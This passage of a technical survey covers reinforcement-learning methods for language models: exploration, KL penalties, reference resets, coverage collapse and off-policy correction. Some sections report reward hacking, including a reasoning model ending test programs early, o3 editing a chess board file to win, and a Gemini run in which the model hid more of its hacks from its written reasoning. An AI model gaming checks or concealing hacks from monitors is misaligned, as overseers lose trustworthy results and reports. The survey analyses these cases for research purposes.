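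Two other comparisons in the paper need an explanation before they can count as evidence. One adds the novelty bonus directly to DAPO, and the other runs DAPO four times as long. For all three models and all seven values of $k$, the longer run's score is within 0.01 points of the midpoint between ordinary DAPO and one round of ExpDis. The score with the direct bonus is always within 0.01 points of three quarters of the way from the starting model to ordinary DAPO. Separate measurements would not normally line up like this. The claim that separating the two models caused the gain over ordinary DAPO depends on these comparisons, although the gain itself does not.

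### Why easy problems can slow hard ones

A bonus can only change how often a model tries the solutions it is able to produce, and on most of their training problems Qu and colleagues saw no correct solution in 32 attempts. One proposed remedy is to train for pass@k directly. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

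With $k = 8$, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 7.5, and one it solves half the time gets 0.06. This shifts effort towards hard problems, but the estimate of $\nabla p$ is still zero if every attempt fails. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, larger $k$ led to fewer solved problems. They add that this objective gives some of the reward to wrong attempts, which weakens the signal from a rare success.

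Another approach is to add easier problems to the training set, in the hope that skills learned on them carry over to the hard ones. In one experiment, 256 hard problems were mixed with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first, but then levelled off lower than when training on the hard problems alone. Mixing in problems with a 60% success rate was worse still.

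They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of on-policy training to keep improving where it already earns reward. For a single choice between right and wrong, the gradient with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing right. This is 0.21 when $p$ is 30% and 0.001 when $p$ is 0.1%, so an easy problem dominates updates to the weights it shares with a hard one. In a test that paired a hard problem with an easy one, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning of the hard problem, while an equally easy but closely related one sped it up slightly.

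### Starting from part of a solution

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) puts the beginning of a human-written solution in the prompt and instructs the model to continue from there. The software tries several lengths and picks the shortest beginning from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, it uses a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard prompts in training include this help. The model learns only from its own continuations.

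The table gives results in per cent, with no help in the prompt. The hard problems are the ones used for training. HMMT is a competition usually harder than the AIME.

| Training problems | Hard problems: pass@1 / pass@16 | AIME 2025: pass@1 | HMMT 2025: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
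| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Most of the rise from 48% to 58% on the 2025 AIME, which the paper's summary highlights, came from the easy problems, since the same mixture of easy and hard problems reached 57.2% without POPE. POPE's own contribution is clearest on the hard problems, where it largely removed the harm done by the easy ones. The starting model solved 7.4% of these hard problems within 16 new attempts, so it could already solve some of them, though rarely.

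Supervised training on the complete human solutions worked badly. Afterward, the model solved 2.0% of the hard problems in one attempt, and its AIME score fell to 33.9%. The solutions differed greatly in style from the model's own reasoning.

Practice with help can improve attempts without it by teaching the model to finish from steps it already sometimes reaches alone. Suppose a model reaches the key intermediate step of a proof in 5% of its attempts and can finish from there 1% of the time, so it solves the problem once in 2,000 attempts. If guided practice raises the chance of finishing from that step to 60%, the unguided success rate becomes 3%, and a group of eight attempts contains a success 22% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use these successes to reinforce the path to the key step as well.

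This requires the model to reach, without help, situations similar to those it practised in. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models do so because they go back over earlier steps, so a guided attempt also includes situations close to the original question. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the given text, and it solved more problems with help but fewer without, which supports their explanation.

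### What the guarantees require

Active exploration can greatly reduce the number of rewards a learner needs, but it does not similarly reduce the amount of text the model has to generate. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that accesses a language model by sampling from it needs at least on the order of the smaller of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ samples, the same limit that applies to online DPO's reward queries. XPO needs few rewards, but nobody knows whether its optimisation problem can be solved in polynomial time, even for a softmax over fixed features.

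Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few rewards and runs in time polynomial in $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. It draws many responses from the base model and uses them to narrow the search before collecting rewards. They also prove that methods which explore only by updating the policy, without this extra sampling, cannot match it in polynomial time. Under further assumptions, exploring one token at a time replaces the coverage of whole responses with that of single tokens. If the best response consists of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 under the base model, this reduces the coverage value from ten billion to ten.

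Each classical idea therefore has a version that runs on a large model, but the guarantee does not carry over to it.

| Idea | What the guarantee assumes | What runs in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | An exact search over every reward function that fits the data | An extra term in the DPO loss |
| Representation bonus | Fixed features and a memory of all earlier responses | Features that change with the model, and a memory of one batch |
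| Greedy sampling with a KL penalty | The exact best policy for the fitted preferences | A few gradient steps towards that policy |
| Restarting from useful states | Rewards and values linear in known features | The beginning of a known solution in the prompt |

Needing fewer reward checks matters most when each check takes a lot of work. For mathematics problems with an answer key, checking takes almost no effort and generation takes most of the computation, but checking a newly designed protein requires laboratory work. Tuyls and colleagues simulated the protein case by using a structure-prediction program in place of the laboratory, with 2,048 generated sequences for each prompt. Finding a plausible protein took an average of 240 checks with random selection and 6.7 with selection by novelty.

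## Staying close to the starting model: imperfect rewards, the KL penalty and reference resets

Exploration pushes a model towards responses it seldom gives, while the KL penalty keeps it close to a reference policy, usually the starting model. Developers adopted the penalty because they did not fully trust their reward models, and many dropped it once they could check answers automatically. Theory from 2026 gives another reason for a penalty, which applies even when the reward is exact, but this penalty needs a reference that is updated as the model changes.

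### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The derivation of DPO used the optimum of this objective without proving it. The proof starts from a guess:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

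Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log\left(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right) + \beta \log Z$. When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference policy cancels:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$$

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference". Responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference, and a response that the reference never gives still has zero probability.

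Suppose a coding agent has three possible responses to a bug report, and a reward model scores a real fix slightly lower than a hack that makes the tests pass without fixing the bug.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine repair | 0.8 | 30% | 66% | 35% |
| Failed repair | 0 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Hack | 1 | 1% | 3% | 65% |
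| Average reward | | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

Weakening the penalty always raises the average reward, but the share of genuine repairs peaks at about 89%, when $\beta$ is near 0.18. With a weaker penalty, the error in the reward starts to outweigh the low probability that the reference policy assigns to the hack.

In practice nobody knows where this peak lies. OpenAI's first experiments with RLHF on language models, in 2019, therefore fixed a target for the divergence and let the software adjust $\beta$. As Lambert describes it, the rule was

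$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

If the divergence is 20% or more above the target, $\beta$ grows by 2%. Different runs then end at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. Later software mostly went back to a small constant $\beta$, such as 0.05.

### Maximum entropy and trust regions

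The KL penalty generalises the older entropy bonus described in the last section. If the reference policy gives each of $N$ responses the same probability, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log N - H(\pi)$, and the objective becomes the expected reward plus $\beta H(\pi)$, up to a constant. This is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

For a language model, the uniform distribution is a poor reference. With a weight of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the entropy bonus left the right token with a probability of only 15%. With a KL penalty of the same weight and a pretrained reference model that gives the right token a probability of 1%, the optimal policy gives it 99.6%.

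When a task has several steps, both versions replace the ordinary value of a state with a "soft" one:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

After the prefix "17 × 24 = 40", the reference model writes the correct "8" 70% of the time, and the soft value is 0.85 for $\beta = 0.5$. The soft value approaches the average return of 0.7 as $\beta$ grows and the best return of 1 as $\beta$ shrinks. For an agent, $Q$ also averages over the environment's possible replies, because the policy can change the probabilities of its own actions but not of the replies.

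TRPO, the method from 2015 that PPO simplified, uses the divergence differently. Each update solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le \delta$$

The limit $\delta$ defines a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy in which data from that policy still predict the effect of a change. Under the underlying theorem, the true return falls short of the prediction by at most $4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest divergence in any state, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, this factor is 39,600, which would allow only tiny steps, so TRPO uses a value of $\delta$ chosen by hand. Language models usually use $\gamma = 1$, which makes the factor infinite,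 so this form of the theorem provides no guarantee for them.

A trust region limits only the size of each update, so a policy can stay within TRPO's limit at every update and still end up very far from the starting model. A penalty towards the starting model limits the total change.

### When the reward is a proxy

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a policy moves far from its starting point to increase its score from a learned reward model. Asking people to judge responses throughout every run would have taken too long, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised language models against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

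With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If $a$ is three times $b$, for example, the gold score is highest at a divergence of about 55, and at about 400 the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies had higher peaks.

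Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given divergence from the starting model, but not its gold score. In these experiments, the penalty therefore worked much like stopping the run earlier, by limiting how far the policy moved from the starting model. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A fixed check has no learned preferences to exploit, but an agent that can run code may find a way around it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a reasoning model training on coding tasks had learned to end the test program early, which the grader counted as a pass. Composer's invalid tool calls, described earlier, are a similar case from training on live users.

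Finished models do this too. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a much stronger chess engine. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The experiment tested finished models, so it does not show which part of their training produced the behaviour.

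A KL penalty can help against such hacks when the model can also solve the task honestly. If an honest solution and a hack both earn 1, the formula for the optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so a hack that starts out much rarer than the honest solution stays much rarer. This protection disappears on tasks that the model can't solve honestly, as in the chess games. Suppose every honest attempt earns 0 and the reference policy uses the hack once in a million attempts. The optimum uses it 2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, and 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. Designers who use a weak penalty therefore still need to repair the check or remove impossible tasks.

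Penalising hacks can also backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words became 61% rarer during the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

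### How the best response can vanish while reward rises

Huang and colleagues show that staying close to a reference policy can matter even when the reward is exactly right. They prove that REINFORCE can make the best response exponentially rare while the average reward rises at every step. They call this coverage collapse, where response coverage is the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, so the collapse is not caused by sampling noise or interference through shared weights.

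Their example has one prompt. The best response has reward 1 and starting probability 1/6. The second-best has reward $1 - 3\varepsilon$ and starting probability 1/3. About $1/\varepsilon$ failing responses have reward 0 and share the remaining probability of 1/2. The goal is an average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second-best response has reward 0.97, there are 100 failing responses, and the average reward at the start is 1/6 + 0.97/3 = 0.49.

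The gradient for the logit of response $i$ is

$$\pi(i)\,\big(r(i) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The KL penalty contributes nothing to the first step, because the policy still equals the reference. The gradient is therefore 0.51/6 = 0.085 for the best response and 0.48/3 = 0.160 for the second-best. Although the best response has a slightly larger advantage, the model gives the other one twice as often, and the gradient weights each advantage by that frequency.

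The table compares one such step, at a learning rate of 0.2, with the exact optimum of the penalised objective for $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reward | Start | After one gradient step | Exact optimum, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 16.67% | 16.73% | 24.7% |
| Second-best | 0.97 | 33.33% | 33.96% | 48.0% |
| All 100 failures | 0 | 50.00% | 49.31% | 27.3% |

The gradient step raises the probability of both good responses but lowers the odds of the best against the second-best. The exact optimum raises those odds, because it multiplies each probability by a factor that depends only on the reward.

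A rough calculation shows where the gradient steps lead. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the probabilities of the best and second-best responses, each divided by the total probability of the failures. They start at 1/3 and 2/3. The logits of the failures barely move, since each failure is rare. If we also ignore the small difference in reward and the penalty, each $w$ grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so $1/w_1$ and $1/w_2$ fall by equal amounts from their starting values of 3 and 1.5. By the time $1/w_2$ has fallen almost to 0, so that the second-best response has displaced the failures, $1/w_1$ has only fallen to about 1.5. The best response is then about two thirds as likely as all the failures together, so when the failures are down to 0.1%, the best response is at about 0.07%.

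From there the average reward is close to 0.97, and further progress depends on a response that the policy almost never gives. This makes the gradient for that response's logit tiny, so the reward stays nearly flat for a long time.

### Why a fixed penalty does not prevent it

A strong penalty towards the starting model would keep the best response from disappearing, but it would also keep the policy from reaching the goal. At the penalised optimum, the second-best response is $2e^{-3\varepsilon/\beta}$ times as likely as the best. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, it can have a probability of at most about 1/3, half that of the best response. This requires

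$$\beta \le \frac{3\varepsilon}{\ln 4}$$

or about 0.022 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At that strength, a policy that always gives the second-best response scores only 0.024 below the optimum on the penalised objective. The divergence in the penalty averages over responses that the policy itself gives, so a good response that has gone missing adds little to it. Huang and colleagues find that the penalty pulls back strongly only after the best response has already become exponentially rare.

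For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64 and any strength of penalty, they prove that before the policy settles within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, the best response's probability falls below

$$7\,e^{-1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is less than one in ten billion, and reaching the goal takes at least 57 billion steps at the highest learning rate the theorem allows. Best-of-60 sampling from the same starting model would almost always find the best response. But for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound is 0.57, which is uninformative because the response's probability starts at only 0.17. The theorem's most extreme figures therefore apply to differences in reward that few users would notice.

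Collapse can also slow training when the rewards differ by more. In a simulation of a modified example, the best response started with probability 1/16 and the second-best earned a reward of 0.8. REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99, while the remedy described below took 520 with its best setting.

The construction also depends on partial credit. With a strict pass-or-fail reward and a single prompt, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. A model trained only on such rewards can still lose the ability to solve one problem while it improves on others, but this theorem does not explain that. The theorem applies more directly to reward models, length penalties and scores for partly correct work, such as Clay and colleagues' dense reward for the AIME problem, which gave 0.6 for a near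 miss.

### Moving the reference policy

The remedy is to replace the reference policy with the latest model at intervals. Each round then solves a new problem with a strong penalty:

$$\pi_{t+1} \approx \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$$

If every round finds its exact optimum, the factors multiply, and after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\, e^{T r(y)/\beta}$$

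This is the optimum for a fixed reference and a penalty of $\beta/T$. Resets therefore lead to the same policy as a weak penalty, but through nearby optima that are easier to reach. The probability of an optimal response never falls from one round to the next, and the shortfall from the maximum reward is at most $\beta \ln C / T$, where $C$ is the starting model's response coverage. In the example, with $C = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 after 180 rounds, but the formula for $\pi_T$ shows that 47 rounds are enough.

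Real training does not find exact optima, so Huang and colleagues also prove a version with errors. If every round ends within a KL divergence of

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2 \ln(eT)}$$

from its optimum, the shortfall is at most $\beta \ln(2C)/T$. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the starting model did. This theorem covers any kind of policy, but it assumes that each round succeeds, and the tolerance is strict. In the example it is about 0.000000006, for the 249 rounds that this bound requires. Huang and colleagues note that common recipes take only one to four gradient steps per round.

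They prove that gradient steps can meet the tolerance only for a simpler class of policies. In this class, a softmax turns a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response into probabilities, and the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. It corresponds to freezing a pretrained network and training a single layer on top. For a version of PPO with resets and no clipping, the number of gradient steps is then at most about

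$$\frac{C B^3}{\varepsilon^3}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ reflects the size of the features and of the reward's weights. The number of samples has a similar bound, multiplied by the number of features. REINFORCE with a fixed reference can need exponentially many steps on problems in the same class.

Adding PPO's clipping rule extends the bound on the number of samples to other policies, if they can represent each round's optimum and an optimiser finds it. Clipping limits the noise from large probability ratios, but nobody has shown that clipping alone prevents coverage collapse.

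All of this theory treats a whole response as one action. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work, and the features of a real network change during training. The theory therefore gives a reason to test resets for agents, but it isn't evidence that they work.

### A fixed reference, a moving one or none

Resets were in use before this theory. DeepSeekMath reset the reference when it retrained its reward model, and both DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL reset it periodically. ProRL reports that the KL penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow the updates. ProRL also made several other changes, so its results do not isolate the effect of resets.

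Moving the reference removes much of the protection against a faulty reward. In the bug-report example, a penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ holds the hack at 3%. Ten exact rounds with resets are equivalent to $\beta = 0.05$, which raises the hack to 65%. Moving the reference lets the policy keep improving, but an imperfect reward is a reason to keep the reference fixed, or at least to stop the run early. The choice depends on how far one trusts the reward.

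Many recipes have no KL penalty. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two methods for training reasoning models, omit it, and GLM-5's developers removed it from their agent training "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert shows a GRPO run without the penalty on OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Over about a million rollouts, the reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, which he considers healthy. On-policy training tends to stay fairly close to the starting model anyway, as the experiments on forgetting showed.

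There is some direct evidence of the KL penalty's drawbacks. Lambert helped develop TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a terminal. Compared with runs without a penalty, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. Another possible drawback is template collapse, which Wang and colleagues traced partly to the penalty.

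A recipe without an explicit penalty may still have a moving reference. Lambert describes the training of the Kimi K2 and K3 models as using neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy, yet Huang and colleagues count K2's method among those with resets. Its loss for a response is

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\right)^2$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that wrote the current batch and $\bar r(x)$ the average reward for the prompt. Nothing here refers to the starting model, so there is no reference policy in the usual sense. But the loss asks for a limited change relative to $\pi_t$, which is replaced after every batch. With this loss, a response whose reward is 0.5 above average should become $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times as probable, and no more. Online DPO, by contrast, usually keeps the starting model in its loss even though its data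 are fresh, so it has the same optimum as the fixed penalty and can suffer the same collapse.

For agents, drift from the policy that generated the rollouts may be a more pressing problem than drift from the starting model. In TMax, training became less stable once rollouts exceeded ten turns, and the instability was absent below five. Lambert attributes such failures mainly to drift from the rollout policy and notes that recent recipes limit that drift directly.

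## Learning from rollouts of an older model: delay, mismatch and importance sampling

The policy gradient assumes that every rollout comes from the policy being updated, but this is almost never true in large runs. Some of R1-Zero's answers came from a policy 15 updates old, and agents' rollouts can be even older. Classical theory corrects for this exactly with importance sampling, but that correction fails on long text, so training software uses approximations that each leave some error.

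### Why rollouts arrive late

In a synchronous run, generation and training take turns, and training can't start until the slowest rollout finishes. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 3.7 hours to generate 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens on one H100 processor, or 28 minutes on eight. Attempts at a single prompt can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, so most finish early and wait for the longest. Agents also wait for their tools.

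Asynchronous training generates rollouts and updates the policy at the same time, on separate processors. If a rollout takes 30 minutes and an update takes three, the policy has changed ten times by the time the rollout finishes. It may change again while the rollout waits in a queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures these two delays separately. A shorter queue reduces only the time spent waiting, so long tasks produce old data even when the queue is short.

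### Same weights, different probabilities

Some mismatch remains even when the weights are identical, so training that looks on-policy is slightly off-policy. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that training systems generate rollouts with one program and compute gradients with another, and that the two programs give the same tokens slightly different probabilities.

One cause of the mismatch is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that has no number between 2 and 3, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Many developers also widen the mismatch by quantising the copy of the model that generates text, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to make it faster.

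The gap can be much larger in a mixture-of-experts model, where a small router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A rounding error can make the router choose a different expert, which may abruptly change the token probabilities. About 10% of routing decisions differ between the two programs, according to the blog article *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a heavy tail of large probability differences in mixture-of-experts models, but almost none in a model without a router.

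### Reweighting a whole rollout

Importance sampling corrects for samples from the wrong distribution by giving each one a weight. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the rollouts. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of a rollout under $\mu$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\mu}\left[W(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right], \qquad W(\tau) = \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}$$

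The environment's factors are the same in both probabilities, so they cancel. As the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, shows, this leaves

$$W(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The correction is exact if $\mu$ gives a positive probability to everything that the current policy can write.

Suppose an older model continues "17 × 24 = 40" with "8" half the time, while the current model does so 70% of the time. The importance weight is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for "8" and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a wrong digit. The older model's weighted success rate is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, which equals the current model's success rate.

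On long text, small differences multiply. A ratio of 1.001 at every token gives a weight of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens, and a ratio of 0.999 gives about 0.00005. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1, because their average under $\mu$ is exactly 1, but their product still varies enormously. If the ratios are independent and their mean squared deviation from 1 is $\chi^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[W^2\right] = (1+\chi^2)^T$$

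With $\chi^2 = 0.001$, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 3%, this is again about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. The average weight is still 1, but half of all rollouts have a weight below about 0.007, and a few rollouts dominate the update.

The effective sample size measures this loss. For $N$ rollouts with weights $w_i$, the share of the batch that still counts is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}$$

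Four rollouts with importance weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 have an effective sample size of 0.29 times their actual number, so they carry about as much information as 1.2 on-policy rollouts.

This problem is known in classical theory as the curse of horizon, because the variance of the importance-sampling estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Li and Liu give an exponential bound of this kind for language models. A pass-or-fail reward does not prevent this growth, because the importance weight that multiplies the reward has no upper limit. Each token counts as a step, so a task of ten turns can have thousands of steps.

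### What each correction gives up

PPO avoids the product by multiplying each token's gradient by that token's own ratio. This corrects for the choice of token in each state, but the states still come from the old policy. Suppose the old policy began 30% of its solutions by guessing, and the current policy does so 0.3% of the time. If the two policies continue such solutions in the same way, every later ratio is about 1, so the update gives the later tokens full weight although the current policy would rarely reach them. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes how this can make training unstable.

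Li and Liu find that the bias of per-token ratios can grow as $T^2$, the same rate as in Ross and Bagnell's bound for imitation, where the states also come from another policy. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the update follows a surrogate objective that takes states from the old policy and actions from the new one. Improving the surrogate is guaranteed to improve the true objective only while the two policies stay close.

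Truncation replaces a large ratio $\rho$ with a cap $c$. In the arithmetic example, a cap of 1.2 lowers the estimated success rate from 0.7 to 0.6, because truncation underweights outputs that the current model favours more than the older one did. Masking, as in the IcePop method, excludes tokens whose ratios fall outside a set range, so the model learns nothing from them. Han and Hu show that the baseline proof no longer holds when per-token ratios are limited in these ways, so adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update.

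CISPO, a method from MiniMax, caps the importance weight but keeps the gradient of every token. Suppose a token's probability has doubled from 0.001 to 0.002 and its advantage is positive. PPO would clip this token and drop its gradient, while CISPO still raises its probability, with a capped weight. Capping the weight biases the gradient, but it lets the model keep learning from rare tokens.

GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), which Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, takes the geometric mean of the ratios. As *HISPO* (2026) sets out, every token in a response then gets the same factor:

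$$s(\theta) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\right)^{1/T}$$

If every ratio in a 10,000-token response is 1.001, their product is about 22,000, but $s$ is only 1.001. Taking the root also makes large changes in single tokens hard to detect: if one of the 10,000 tokens becomes a thousand times as probable, $s$ rises by only 0.07%. The geometric mean is a stable measure of how far a response has drifted, but it is not the weight that importance sampling requires.

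AReaL, an asynchronous system by Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, separates the policy that wrote the data from the centre of the trust region. With $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$ for the policy just before the current training step, its objective for a token is

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\left(u A,\ \mathrm{clip}(u, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right), \qquad u = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}$$

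Suppose a good token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it and has 0.15 now. Ordinary PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ stops raising the probability at 0.12, so the token gets no gradient. AReaL clips around 0.15 instead, which lets the probability rise to 0.18. The states still come from the old policy, so the bias from using per-token ratios remains.

To separate delay from numerical mismatch exactly, this method needs the probabilities that the training program would have computed with the old weights. These can be hard to obtain because the old weights may be gone by the time a rollout arrives. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) concludes that a substitute for these probabilities can help but remains an approximation.

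In routing replay for mixture-of-experts models, the generating program records which experts it used for each token, and the training program uses the same ones. This removes a source of abrupt differences between the two programs, but it trains experts that the router might no longer choose. It also does not make the data more recent, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that no numerical fix does.

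### Drift and score centering

A small mismatch can do disproportionate harm because its effect can build up over successive updates. Suppose the training copy of a model writes "8" with probability 0.7, while the quantised copy that generates the rollouts writes it with probability 0.6. Every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The update raises the logit of "8" by 0.3 when the generating copy writes "8" and lowers it by 0.7 otherwise. The average change is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.1, whereas on-policy it would be zero.

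The update thus pulls the training copy towards the generating copy. The software then sends the new weights to the generating copy, quantisation opens the gap again, and the next update pulls in the same direction. Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. At a given point in the text, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar{s} + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)$$

where $q$ is the generating copy's distribution over the next token, $s$ is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability in the training copy, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$ under $q$. The first term is the drift, and only the second depends on which tokens led to reward. Imitating another model involves a similar pull, but that model stays fixed, so training settles down. GRPO's baseline reduces the drift without removing it, because it averages over whole attempts, and some partial answers have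 better prospects than others.

Score centering subtracts $\bar{s}$ from the gradient of each sampled token. If only "8" earns a reward, the expected change in its logit is 0.18 without centering and 0.24 with it, while the true on-policy value is 0.21. Both estimates are off by 0.03, but centering removes the drift that would occur even without any useful reward. According to *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), collecting more data would not remove this drift, because it is a bias, not noise. The error that remains after centering comes from measuring the covariance under the copy of the model that generated the tokens.

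Exact centering requires the probability of every possible next token. Storing these probabilities for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most probable tokens at each step and estimate the rest from the training copy's probabilities. This worked as well as exact centering.

Marek and Ryabinin trained a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics. With mild quantisation, even an uncorrected policy gradient was stable. With the most severe quantisation, training accuracy reached 30% with score centering and 12% with truncated ratios, and ended below 5% with every other method. In a test with a smaller model, they refreshed the generating copy only every 64 updates, and score centering worked best when combined with truncated or masked ratios. PPO collapsed under quantisation but not under this delay,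 so the two kinds of mismatch need different remedies. They deliberately made the mismatch severe and kept the responses short, so the gaps between methods may differ in size in ordinary runs.

### How asynchronous systems limit the delay

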